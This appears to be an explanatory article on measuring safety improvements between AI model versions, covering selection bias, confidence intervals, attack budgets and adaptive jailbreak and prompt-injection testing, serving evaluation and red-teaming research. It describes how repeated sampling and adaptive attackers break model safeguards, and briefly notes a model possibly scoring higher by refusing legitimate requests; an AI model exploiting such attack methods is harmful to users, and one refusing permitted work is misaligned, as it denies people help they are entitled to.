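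OpenAI also replaced its older tests of disallowed content with difficult conversations from real use. It built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. These tests leave room to measure improvement, but they put the existing models at a disadvantage.

### Selection against the baseline

Suppose an old model and a new one are identical, and each fails on any prompt 20% of the time. The developer runs 1,000 prompts once on the old model and keeps the 200 on which it failed. The new model fails on about 40 of those 200. Since the old model failed on all of them, the new one appears 80% safer.

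Statisticians call a similar effect the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes how it arises when researchers choose instructions for a model. If a researcher tries several sets of instructions and picks the one with the highest score, that score is probably too high, because it was partly due to luck. In the safety test, the developer has picked the prompts on which the old model did badly partly by chance.

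The effect is smaller if some prompts are consistently hard. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 prompts always defeat both models, and each model fails on the other 900 10% of the time. The old model fails on 190 prompts in all. The new model fails on about 109 of those and appears 43% safer, even though the models are still identical.

To remove this error, the developer should use the old model's first responses only to choose the prompts, then generate new responses from both models. In the first example, the old model would also fail on about 40 of the 200 prompts the second time, and the apparent improvement would disappear.

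### Attacks tailored to the old model

Generating new responses does not solve the problem if an attacker has searched for weaknesses specific to the old model. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks. Each model always fails on 200 of them and always resists the rest, but only 40 attacks defeat both. If the developer tests the new model on the 200 attacks that defeat the old one, it fails on only 40 of them, or 20%, however many times the developer repeats the test, even though the two models are equally vulnerable across all 1,000 attacks.

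The developer should therefore run the same attacker against each model, with the same attack budget, and test both sets of attacks on both models. In this example, an attacker who found every weakness would produce these results:

| Attacks | Old model's failures | New model's failures |
|---|---|---|
| 200 found against the old model | 200 | 40 |
| 200 found against the new model | 40 | 200 |
| All 360 different attacks | 200 | 200 |

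The first row alone suggests an 80% improvement, but the full table shows that neither model is safer.

The method also works when there is a real improvement. If the new model had only 50 weaknesses, 40 of them shared with the old one, the combined set would contain 210 attacks. The old model would fail on 200 and the new one on 50, which gives the correct reduction of 75%. A real attacker misses some weaknesses but has two chances to find those that the models share. The combined set will therefore contain too many shared weaknesses and tend to understate the difference.

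Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found this kind of bias in tests of language understanding and common sense. They used each of 18 models in turn to remove easy questions, then ranked all 18 on the questions that remained. A model usually fell several places when the filter used the same pretrained model, and never rose. The researchers fine-tuned the filter and the ranked model separately, so the two probably shared weaknesses from pretraining.

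Filtering with the strongest models also made the rankings unstable and left more questions that human annotators disagreed on. A developer who selects prompts because a model failed on them may likewise collect ambiguous requests and grading errors. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a test's difficulty with the model that helped create it.

One way to check for the bias is to choose some prompts without using the old model or related models. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, did this for five companies whose models had helped to select the questions. It rescored each company's models on questions chosen without that company's model, and compared the change in their scores with the change for all the other models. The differences for OpenAI and Google were too small to matter.

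### GPT-6 Astra's static jailbreak test

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with its predecessors is a real case of selection against the baseline. The company used a fixed set of prompts that attacker models, including GPT-Red, had written to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half the prompts in each category came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. OpenAI ran all the models without the other safeguards in its products. The table shows the share of prompts that each model failed to refuse, calculated from OpenAI's reported refusal rates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

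| Category | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 88.5% (85.1–91.7) | 94.2% (91.9–96.4) | 2.7% (1.3–4.4) |
| Biology, severe | 87.9% (84.5–91.2) | 89.7% (86.5–92.6) | 1.8% (0.5–3.2) |
| Violence, moderate | 77.7% (73.5–81.9) | 78.4% (74.3–82.4) | 5.3% (3.2–7.5) |
| Violence, severe | 62.0% (57.0–66.9) | 51.7% (46.7–56.8) | 1.7% (0.5–3.1) |
| Cybersecurity | 43.0% (37.9–48.1) | 41.0% (35.9–46.1) | 8.5% (5.6–11.6) |

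The intervals are narrow enough to rule out chance as the explanation for Astra's lead, but they do not account for the choice of prompts. OpenAI says in the system card that it expected the older models to do badly because the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat them, and that the results do not represent ordinary use. OpenAI had announced the cybersecurity figures two days before publishing the card, without mentioning how it had produced the prompts.

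The choice of prompts also makes it hard to compare the two older models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, about half the share that GPT-5.5 Thinking refused. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been less robust, or the attackers may have aimed more of their prompts at it. OpenAI did not report how many prompts targeted each model.

The figures also don't show that Astra is safer on violence than on cybersecurity, because the prompts in one category may be harder than those in another. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this problem in other jailbreak studies.

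OpenAI did not publish separate results for the held-out attacker, but the overall rates set limits on them. Astra failed on 2.7% of the high-risk biology prompts. If all those failures were in the held-out half, it failed on 5.4% of that half, which is the highest rate possible. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 94.2% of all the prompts, so it failed on at least 88.4% of the held-out half. Astra was therefore much more resistant to those prompts, which is good evidence that its training generalised beyond the attackers OpenAI had trained it on.

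In cybersecurity, the limits are too wide to show this. Astra could have failed on up to 17% of the held-out half, and GPT-5.6 Sol on between 0% and 82%.

The held-out attacker's prompts were also aimed at earlier models, so they don't remove the selection against the baseline. For a fairer estimate of the improvement, OpenAI would need to have the same attackers search for weaknesses in Astra, with the same budget, and then try the resulting prompts on GPT-5.6 Sol.

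## Calculating the improvement and its margin of error

The developer runs both models on the same prompts and grades the responses, which gives a failure rate for each model. The two rates can be combined into a single figure in several ways, and the choice can make the same result look trivial or enormous. The figure also has a margin of error, which announcements often leave out.

### Four measures of a change

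The old model's failure rate is p₀ and the new model's is p₁. The results in the table are for p₀ = 10% and p₁ = 2%.

| Measure | Formula | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point difference | p₀ − p₁ | 8 points | How many fewer failures are there per 100 test prompts? |
| Relative reduction | (p₀ − p₁) ÷ p₀ | 80% | What share of the old model's failures has gone? |
| Ratio | p₀ ÷ p₁ | 5 times fewer | How many failures did the old model have for each one the new model has? |
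| Odds ratio | [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)] ÷ [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] | 5.4 | By what factor have the odds of a failure fallen? |

The relative reduction equals 1 − 1/ratio, so either figure can be calculated from the other. OpenAI's "6x fewer failures" for GPT-5.6 is a reduction of 83%. The ratio is more useful when few failures remain. A 99% reduction leaves a fifth as many failures as a 95% reduction, which is easier to see from the ratios, 100 and 20, than from the percentages.

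The odds of a failure are the number of failures divided by the number of acceptable responses, so a 10% failure rate means odds of 1 to 9. The odds ratio between two models is close to the ratio of their failure rates when failures are rare, but can differ greatly from it when failures are common. On the high-risk biology prompts in OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 94.2% and GPT-6 Astra 2.7%. The ratio of the failure rates is about 35, but the odds ratio is about 585.

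Statisticians use odds ratios partly because they come from logistic regression, which can separate the effect of the model from that of other factors, such as the type of attack. But most readers will take "3.6 times the odds" to mean "3.6 times as likely". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 in tests of whether the model changed people's beliefs more effectively than a method without AI. The card doesn't give the underlying rates. If the other method changed the beliefs of half the participants, Gemini changed those of 78%, or 1.6 times as many. If the other method succeeded with 10%, Gemini succeeded with 29%, or 2.9 times as many.

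### GPT-4's published improvements

OpenAI said GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. This is a relative reduction, so it could describe a fall from 50% to 9% or from 0.5% to 0.09%. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the first would mean 410 fewer failures and the second about four. OpenAI published the rates only as a bar chart, so readers have to estimate them from the heights of the bars.

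OpenAI also said that GPT-4 followed its policies on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, "29% more often". This would normally mean a relative increase, but it could mean percentage points, as could the 52% improvement OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 Instant. The company's claim of a 40% improvement in factual accuracy is ambiguous in the same way.

The 82% is a reduction in failures and the 29% is an increase in acceptable responses, so the larger figure doesn't necessarily mean a larger improvement. Both could describe the same result. If the share of acceptable responses rose from 73.9% to 95.3%, there would be 29% more acceptable responses and 82% fewer failures.

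OpenAI reported a third result properly, by giving the rates for both models. On RealToxicityPrompts, a public test in which a model continues the beginning of a text, GPT-3.5 produced toxic text 6.48% of the time and GPT-4 0.73%. A reader can use these rates to calculate any of the measures: a fall of 5.75 percentage points, a reduction of 89%, or 8.9 times fewer failures.

### Four descriptions of one result

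For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the success rate in defending against indirect prompt injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. All of these descriptions are correct:

| Description | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Success rose by 3.56 percentage points | 99.79 − 96.23 |
| 3.7% more successes | 3.56 ÷ 96.23 |
| 94% fewer failures | 3.56 ÷ 3.77 |
| 18 times fewer failures | 3.77 ÷ 0.21 |

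"3.7% more successes" makes the improvement look smaller than it is, because even a perfect model could have had only 3.9% more. Failures matter most to someone deciding whether to let the model read their email, and they fell from about 38 to 2 per 1,000 queries. These rates are averages over all the attacker's queries, not the share of goals achieved within an attack budget. The sentence in the system card doesn't name the earlier model, but it is probably GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI uses for comparison in the card's overview.

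Rounding matters when the failure rate is close to zero. OpenAI gives Astra's success rate against direct injections as 99.99%, so its failure rate could be from 0.005% to 0.015%. GPT-5.6's failure rate on GPT-Red's direct injections was 0.05%, which could be from 0.045% to 0.055% before rounding. If OpenAI used the same test for both, GPT-5.6 failed between 3 and 11 times as often as Astra.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) rounds more heavily. It lists violation rates of 0.00 for plain harmful requests and, when the user attempts a jailbreak, 0.01 for one configuration of the model and 0.02 for another. A rate of 0.00 could mean no violations or nearly 5 in 1,000. The second configuration could have almost the same jailbreak rate as the first (1.5% against 1.49%) or nearly five times as high a rate (2.49% against 0.5%). Raw counts would remove the doubt.

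### Units and signs in Google's model cards

Google DeepMind publishes a model card, a short document on testing and intended use, with each Gemini model. The cards report safety results as changes from an earlier model, and the company made these changes easier to read during 2026. The tables in the February card for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the May card, *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), give every change with a percent sign. The text calls them "absolute percentage" changes, which presumably means percentage points, but a reader who saw only the table could easily take −3.9% for a relative reduction. If the old failure rate was 10%, the new one would be 6.1% if the change is in percentage points and 9.6% if it is relative.

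The column heading in *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (July 2026) specified percentage points, but most of the figures below it still had percent signs. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (August 2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (September 2026) used "pp" for percentage points instead.

The signs were confusing too. A minus sign means an improvement in the safety scores, which seem to be failure rates, but a decline in the score that measures the tone of refusals. In the first two cards, readers had to rely on colour to tell which changes were improvements. The May card's colour keys conflict, with improvements in blue according to the text and in green according to a footnote. Since July, the tables have stated whether a lower or higher score is better.

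The table below leaves out the scores for tone and refusals. Lower is better in all three columns of scores.

| Model and baseline | Text | Multilingual | Images | Google's overall description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Pro vs 3.0 Pro | +0.10% | +0.11% | −0.33% | "outperforms" |
| 3.5 Flash vs 3 Flash | −3.9% | −2.6% | 0% | "outperforms" |
| 3.6 Flash vs 3.5 Flash | −1.35% | −5.45% | 0% | "outperforms" |
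| 3.7 Flash vs 3.6 Flash | +1.17pp | −0.48pp | No change | "performs similarly" |
| 3.8 Flash vs 3.7 Flash | −0.4pp | +5.4pp | 0.0pp | "performs similarly" |

Google DeepMind's descriptions of its safety results are more favorable than the figures justify. It wrote that Gemini 3.1 Pro outperformed its predecessor on safety, although the model did slightly worse on two of the three safety scores. Changes of a tenth of a point are probably noise, so the model card is more accurate where it calls the results consistent with the earlier ones. On the multilingual score, where lower is better, the company described a 5.45-point fall in July as outperforming the previous model, but wrote in September that multilingual safety had "regressed slightly" when the score rose by 5.4 points.

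None of the five cards gives the failure rates themselves. The September increase of 5.4 percentage points would make a multilingual rate of 1% more than six times as high, but would raise a rate of 40% by only 14% in relative terms. If the score is a failure rate, Gemini 3.8 Flash must fail on at least 5.4% of the multilingual test, because the earlier rate can't have been below zero.

Changes reported in different model cards cannot be reliably added together, because Google DeepMind revises its tests between cards and warns that the results are not directly comparable. If the tests had stayed the same, the total change in the multilingual score of −0.53 (the sum of −5.45, −0.48 and +5.4) would suggest that Gemini 3.8 Flash is about as safe in other languages as Gemini 3.5 Flash was. If each card gave the rates for both models, readers could at least see how much the revisions had changed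 a model's score.

The company reviews flagged responses by hand and says that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or "not egregious". This is reassuring about severity, but false positives alone would raise the new model's score only if the grader made more of them on that model than on the earlier one. The cards don't report how many it made on each model.

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on October 13, 2026. The company also published *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is more than 90 pages long and has separate sections on resistance to jailbreaks in cybersecurity and in chemistry and biology.

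### Calculating a confidence interval

If a developer repeated a test with new prompts from the same source, the number of failures would change somewhat by chance. A 95% confidence interval shows how large this variation could be. Over many repetitions, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.

Suppose that a developer gives each model 2,000 prompts. The old model fails on 60 (3%) and the new one on 30 (1.5%), a reduction of 50%. If each model had its own random sample of prompts, the interval would take four steps to calculate:

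1. Divide the new rate by the old one, which gives 0.5.
2. Calculate the standard error of the logarithm of that number: √(1/30 − 1/2,000 + 1/60 − 1/2,000) = 0.221. The logarithm is necessary because a ratio can't fall below zero but can rise without limit, so its margin of error is lopsided.
3. Multiply the standard error by 1.96, the usual multiplier for 95% confidence, and raise e to the result. This gives 1.54.
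4. Divide 0.5 by 1.54 and multiply it by 1.54, which gives 0.32 and 0.77.

The new model's failure rate is therefore between 32% and 77% of the old one's, a reduction of 23% to 68%. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, with an interval of about 0.6 to 2.4. This is good evidence that the new model fails less often, but the size of the improvement remains uncertain.

The margin of error in the relative reduction depends mainly on the number of failures. In step 2, 1/30 and 1/60 are much larger than 1/2,000, so the same 60 and 30 failures in 20,000 prompts would give almost the same interval. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol had received 200 flags and Astra 100, the interval would run from a 36% reduction to a 61% reduction. With 20 and 10 flags in the same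 number of tasks, it would run from a 77% reduction to a 7% increase.

Readers can roughly estimate the size of a test from a published interval. If OpenAI calculated the intervals in its fixed jailbreak test in the usual way, the test had about 360 prompts in each category, and Astra's 2.7% failure rate in high-risk biology represents about ten failed responses. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 35 times as often, but the interval for that ratio is about 19 to 64. The same result expressed as a relative reduction is 97%, with an interval of 95% to 98%, which looks far more precise.

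There can be a clear difference between two models even when their separate intervals overlap, though people often conclude otherwise. If the old model fails on 60 of 2,000 prompts and the new one on 38, the separate intervals are about 2.3% to 3.7% and 1.3% to 2.5%, which overlap. But the interval for the difference is 0.1 to 2.1 points, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

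These intervals allow for chance, but not for grading errors or an unfair choice of prompts.

### When a model has no failures

A model that never fails in a test may still fail in use. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent prompts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so a developer who sees no failures can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%.

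When no prompt produces a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of prompts. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 prompts without a failure, and a single failure would raise the limit above 0.1%.

In Zhang's experiment, the rate was 5.0% for GPT-4.1 and 0.0% for MiniMax M2, an apparent reduction of 100%. The experiment used 400 requests, so the upper limit for MiniMax M2's rate is about 0.75%. Even if GPT-4.1's rate is exactly right, the reduction could be as small as 85%.

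### How many prompts a test needs

Before running a test, the developer should decide how small an improvement it needs to detect. The usual aim is 80% power, an 80% chance that the test will find a statistically significant difference if the improvement is real. A difference is significant here if its 95% interval excludes zero. The approximate number of prompts for each model is:

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

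The 7.85 comes from (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the 95% confidence and 0.84 the 80% power.

| True fall in the failure rate | Prompts per model | Expected failures, old and new |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 430 | 43 and 22 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 | 47 and 23 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 47,000 | 47 and 24 |
| 1% to 0.8% | 35,000 | 350 and 280 |

Detecting that the failure rate has halved takes about 70 failures across the two models, however rare failures are. As models get safer, finding that many failures takes more prompts, which is one reason developers switch to harder tests. Smaller improvements also take more prompts to detect. Detecting a drop from 1% to 0.8% takes more than seven times as many prompts as detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%.

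A test that is too small is also likely to exaggerate any improvement it finds. With 1,000 prompts per model, a true fall from 1% to 0.5% would be significant only about a quarter of the time. To be significant, the observed difference would have to be at least about 0.75 percentage points, which is 1.5 times the true difference. If developers announce only their significant results, the published improvements from small tests will be too large on average.

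### Using the same prompts for both models

Most developers give both models the same prompts, so they can calculate a narrower interval than the one above. Suppose that the 60 and 30 failures occurred on these prompts:

| | New model fails | New model passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model fails** | 25 | 35 |
| **Old model passes** | 5 | 1,935 |

Both models fail on 25 prompts and pass 1,935, so those prompts don't show which model is safer. The evidence comes from the other 40, on which only one model fails. If the models were equally safe, each would be equally likely to be the one that fails, as with 40 tosses of a coin. A split at least as uneven as 35 to 5 would happen by chance about once in 700,000 tests. Statisticians call this comparison McNemar's test.

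The standard error in step 2 becomes √(40 ÷ (60 × 30)), or 0.149. The reduction is still 50%, but its interval narrows from 23–68% to 33–63%. In percentage points, the interval is now 0.9 to 2.1.

The method can settle cases that would otherwise be unclear. Suppose the new model fails on 48 prompts instead of 30, and the old model also fails on 45 of those 48. Failures fall by 20%. If the developer ignores the pairing, the interval runs from a 45% reduction to a 16% increase. Accounting for the pairing narrows the interval to a reduction of 7% to 31%.

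Readers can't do this calculation from the two totals, so developers should publish how many prompts got unsafe responses from both models, how many from only the old one, and how many from only the new one. The last group is also worth reading, because the old model handled those requests safely and the new one does not.

### Similar prompts

All these calculations assume that each prompt is a separate piece of evidence. Many sets of adversarial prompts contain near-copies, such as the templates that some of Anthropic's crowd workers reused with a word or two changed. If a model resists one version, it will probably resist the others.

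If the 2,000 prompts consist of 100 templates with 20 versions of each, the effective number of prompts is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per template. ρ measures how similar the results are within a template, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. Even if ρ is only 0.1, the 2,000 prompts give about as much information as 690 independent ones. The original interval, a reduction of 23–68%, would then run from a 76% reduction to a 5% increase, so the test would no longer show a clear improvement.

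A developer can use a cluster bootstrap to account for the similarity between versions of the same template. A program draws 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and includes all 20 versions each time it draws a template. It then calculates the improvement on that set. The program repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If it keeps both models' results together for each prompt, the interval also accounts for the models having been tested on the same prompts.

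Repeated responses to one prompt need the same treatment. Ten responses to each of 200 prompts give a better estimate of the failure rate on those 200 but no information about any others, so they are not equivalent to 2,000 prompts. The groups are harder to define when a single automated attacker has written all the prompts, because the prompts may share a tactic without sharing any wording. The developer can then group them by tactic.

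### Categories that got worse

An overall improvement can hide a decline in one category, especially a small one. In this invented example, the new model has 60% fewer failures in total but more than three times as many on self-harm:

| Category | Prompts | Old model's failures | New model's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 500 | 75 | 15 |
| Violence | 400 | 20 | 9 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 5 | 16 |
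| **Total** | 1,000 | 100 | 40 |

With 500 self-harm prompts and 100 on cybersecurity, and the same rates in each category, failures would rise from 60 to 92.

Each category has fewer prompts than the whole test, so its interval is wider. On harmful requests that combine text and images, OpenAI found that Astra generally improved on GPT-5.6 Sol and that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". Chance could explain that decline, but it may still be real. Suppose the old model fails on 4 of 200 prompts (2%) and the new one on 8 (4%). If the samples are treated as separate, the interval for the change in failure rate runs from a fall of 1.3 points to a rise of 5.3. The change is not significant, but the failure rate could have more than tripled.

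Some declines will be due to chance. If a developer tests 20 categories in which nothing has changed, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant decline. The best response to such a decline is to retest the category with new prompts, and enough of them to detect a decline that would matter. Developers should retest significant improvements in the same way, because these may also be due to chance.

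### Reporting the result

Both failure rates and the number of prompts are more useful than any headline figure, because readers can calculate the other measures from them. The developer should add the intervals, the conditions of the test and any category that got worse. For the paired example, with invented model names and an invented decline on self-harm, a full report could be a single sentence:

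> Model B (August 2026) broke our content policy on 30 of 2,000 jailbreak prompts (1.5%), compared with 60 (3.0%) for Model A (June 2026). This is a fall of 1.5 percentage points (95% interval 0.9 to 2.1), or a relative fall of 50% (33% to 63%). However, failures on the 200 self-harm prompts rose from 4 to 9. Each prompt was written separately and without using either model. Both models had one attempt per prompt, identical settings and no external filters, and the expert graders did not know which model had responded.

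## Testing with attackers who adapt and try again

Allowing one attempt per prompt against each model makes a comparison fair, but a real attacker whose first attempt fails can repeat it, reword it or try something else. The measured improvement therefore depends on how many attempts the test allows. Two models that look very different after one attempt can look almost equally vulnerable after 500.

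### Replayed, new and adaptive attacks

A developer can replay attacks that worked on earlier models, have a familiar source write new ones, or let an attacker work on the new model directly. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the model's outputs. The attack budget is the number of attempts, or the amount of time or computation, that the attacker may use.

A successful attack in any of these tests proves that the model has a weakness. A low success rate means something different in each:

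| Test | What a low success rate shows |
|---|---|
| Replayed attacks | The model resists those particular attacks, and old weaknesses have not returned |
| New attacks from a source used in training | The model resists that source's kind of attack, including examples it has not seen |
| Adaptive attackers | Attackers of that skill rarely succeed within that budget |

Replaying old attacks on a new model takes little work and is easy to repeat, but it can greatly exaggerate an improvement. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about Gray Swan's public competitions, Zou reports that 15–50% of attacks also work on other models. At that rate, replaying attacks that always worked on an old model would make an unrelated but equally vulnerable one appear 50–85% safer. The error would probably be smaller for successive models from one company, because they probably share more weaknesses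 than unrelated models do.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested it against both old and new attacks. With Astra's other safeguards switched on, neither previously reported jailbreaks nor systematic variations of established attacks led to a working exploit on a cybersecurity benchmark. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found more jailbreaks that obtained help with developing exploits, and it added protections against them. The results may differ partly because help with an exploit is easier to obtain than a working exploit.

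Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Testing with only one adaptive attacker is also not enough, because a review of jailbreak research by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that how well a defence works depends heavily on the attack and on the model it protects.

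### The chance of at least one success

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the result of one attempt has no effect on the others. The chance that an attempt fails is 1 − p, so the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and 99% in 500. Doubling the number of attempts nearly doubles the chance of success at first, but adds less as the chance approaches 100%.

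Researchers sometimes overlook the number of attempts when they compare attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The first method had 392 responses to each request to choose from, while the second had only one. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success, so the two figures cannot show which method is better.

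To test how much repetition alone can achieve, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, 50 times each, at a high temperature and without any jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, the grader judged at least one response harmful. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% with about 50 attempts, and most of the others stayed below 60%. When the team tested 100 other requests, single attempts succeeded only about 20% of the time under most settings.

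The team cautions that the two studies used different graders, although it expects that the graders mostly agreed. The gap between 83% and 88% is therefore too small to show that the best jailbreak beat simple repetition. Both figures also probably overstate the harm, because many of these 160 requests were not clearly harmful. The result is still good evidence that jailbreak tests need a control in which the attacker repeats the plain request the same number of times.

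The formula also applies to false alarms. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail on about 40% of attack goals after 50 attempts at each.

### Fifteen attempts against GPT-6 Astra

In Gray Swan's test of prompt injections, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% with Astra, a relative reduction of 69%. The injections came from competitions held up to April 2026, before OpenAI released either model, so the test is less biased against the older model than OpenAI's static jailbreak test. However, it still replays selected attacks. OpenAI says that Astra had its safeguards enabled, but not whether GPT-5.6 Sol did.

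The formula can show how the result might change with a different budget. If attempts are independent and every scenario is equally difficult, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate for a single attempt is 1 − (1 − 0.270)^(1/15), or about 2.1%. The same calculation gives 0.59% for Astra. The rest of the table follows from these two rates:

| Attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Ratio | Relative reduction |
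|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.59% | 3.5 | 72% |
| 15 | 27.0% | 8.5% | 3.2 | 69% |
| 100 | 87.7% | 44.7% | 2.0 | 49% |
| 500 | Almost 100% | 94.8% | 1.05 | 5% |

The models are the same in every row, but a developer could report a reduction of 72% or 5% depending on how many attempts the attacker gets. The difference in percentage points also varies widely, rising from 1.5 points at one attempt to 43 at 100, then falling to about 5 at 500.

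The number of attempts an attacker needs is a more stable measure. Under the same assumptions, an attacker would need about 33 attempts for an even chance of breaking GPT-5.6 Sol and 117 for Astra. That is about 3.5 times as many, and the ratio is the same for any other chance of success.

How much the improvement matters also depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose 1,000 people's agents each read the same hostile web page once. At the rates in the table, the attack would succeed against about 21 of them if they used GPT-5.6 Sol and about 6 if they used Astra, which is a large benefit to users as a group. But an attacker who needs any one victim would have a more than 99% chance of finding one with either model.

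### Why the simple formula can mislead

Real scenarios are not equally difficult for an attacker. An agent may often follow a hostile instruction that resembles its user's task but never follow one that is obviously out of place. Repeated attempts quickly succeed in the easy scenarios, so later attempts mostly go to the hard ones. The overall success rate then rises more slowly than the formula predicts.

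Ten attempts can break far more scenarios than one, but the increase depends on how success rates vary across scenarios. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success in every scenario, ten independent attempts will break about 89% of them. If attacks always work in a fifth of the scenarios and never in the rest, the average for a single attempt is also 20%, but ten attempts will still break only 20%.

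This also explains why temperature mattered in the experiment with 100 requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found that raising the temperature gave more requests a small chance of success instead of almost none. Over 49 attempts, many of those requests produced a harmful response.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports on another Gray Swan test, in which strong attacks on this Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

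A slightly more complicated assumption fits much better. If each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the other 37%, the predicted success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts are 4.7%, 34% and 63%. An attacker with thousands of attempts or better ideas might succeed in the other scenarios too, but the formula clearly exaggerates what 100 attempts can achieve against this model.

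The same uncertainty applies to Astra. Attacks might always succeed in 27% of scenarios with GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% with Astra, and never in the rest, which is the opposite extreme from the equal-difficulty assumption. The ratio of the two success rates would then stay at 3.2 however many attempts the attacker made. The results for 15 attempts are consistent with both extremes. OpenAI's chart also gives results for one and ten attempts, but only results for 100 or more could show whether Astra's advantage lasts against a persistent attacker.

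The formula can also underestimate how often an adaptive attacker succeeds. The attacker learns from each failure, so the attempts are not independent, and later ones may be more likely to succeed. A developer therefore has to measure success over many attempts instead of calculating it from the single-attempt success rate.

### Astra's test with adaptive attackers

In a separate jailbreak test, OpenAI used attackers that it developed from its internal red teaming. They could question the model over several messages, respond to its answers and change their strategy. Responses were graded on whether they could meaningfully help with a harmful request.

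OpenAI scored the test by the worst case, so a model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of n attempts. A model's score can therefore only stay the same or fall as n increases, and one lapse counts the same as many.

Astra did better than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI had kept these attackers out of training and says they were quite different from the ones it had trained on. This result is stronger evidence of general improvement than Astra's results on the static prompts, because the attackers could look for weaknesses in Astra itself.

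The size of the improvement is harder to judge because OpenAI published the results only as curves on a chart, without the underlying counts. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also improved on earlier models, but OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing more requests, including legitimate ones.

### How long people take to find a failure

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, measured robustness by how long people took to find a failure. It used a task in which failures were easy to recognise. One language model added a sentence to a short story, and a second model, the classifier, had to reject any added sentence in which a character was injured. The classifier failed when it accepted a sentence that included an injury.

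The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples, mostly from fan fiction. They then collected adversarial examples in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote examples that the classifier wrongly accepted.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those examples, and the researchers kept the versions that the classifier still accepted.
3. Contractors wrote more examples with a software tool that suggested edits.

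People labelled the results, and the researchers trained a new classifier after each round. They added about 19,000 adversarial examples in all, and each time they removed as many ordinary examples as they added. Every classifier therefore trained on the same amount of data, so the researchers could attribute the difference between them to the adversarial examples.

The table shows the average time contractors needed to find a failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

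| Method | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Training roughly doubled the time in both cases, but people could still find a failure in less than an hour. For the main comparison, which used the tool, the researchers randomly assigned each contractor to a classifier each day without revealing which one. This kept the effort on each classifier about equal and prevented the contractors' expectations from influencing the result. Developers comparing two language models could use the same design.

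Replaying old attacks would have given a much more favourable result, because the final classifier caught most of the examples that had fooled the earlier ones. But contractors kept finding new examples that fooled it. These fooled the earlier classifiers nearly as often, which suggests that most of them exploited old weaknesses the training had missed, not new ones it had created.

A test on ordinary stories would have shown no improvement, because the original and final classifiers each missed only 2 of 2,447 injuries in a random sample. Timing how long a skilled attacker takes to fool each classifier can reveal a difference with far fewer examples.

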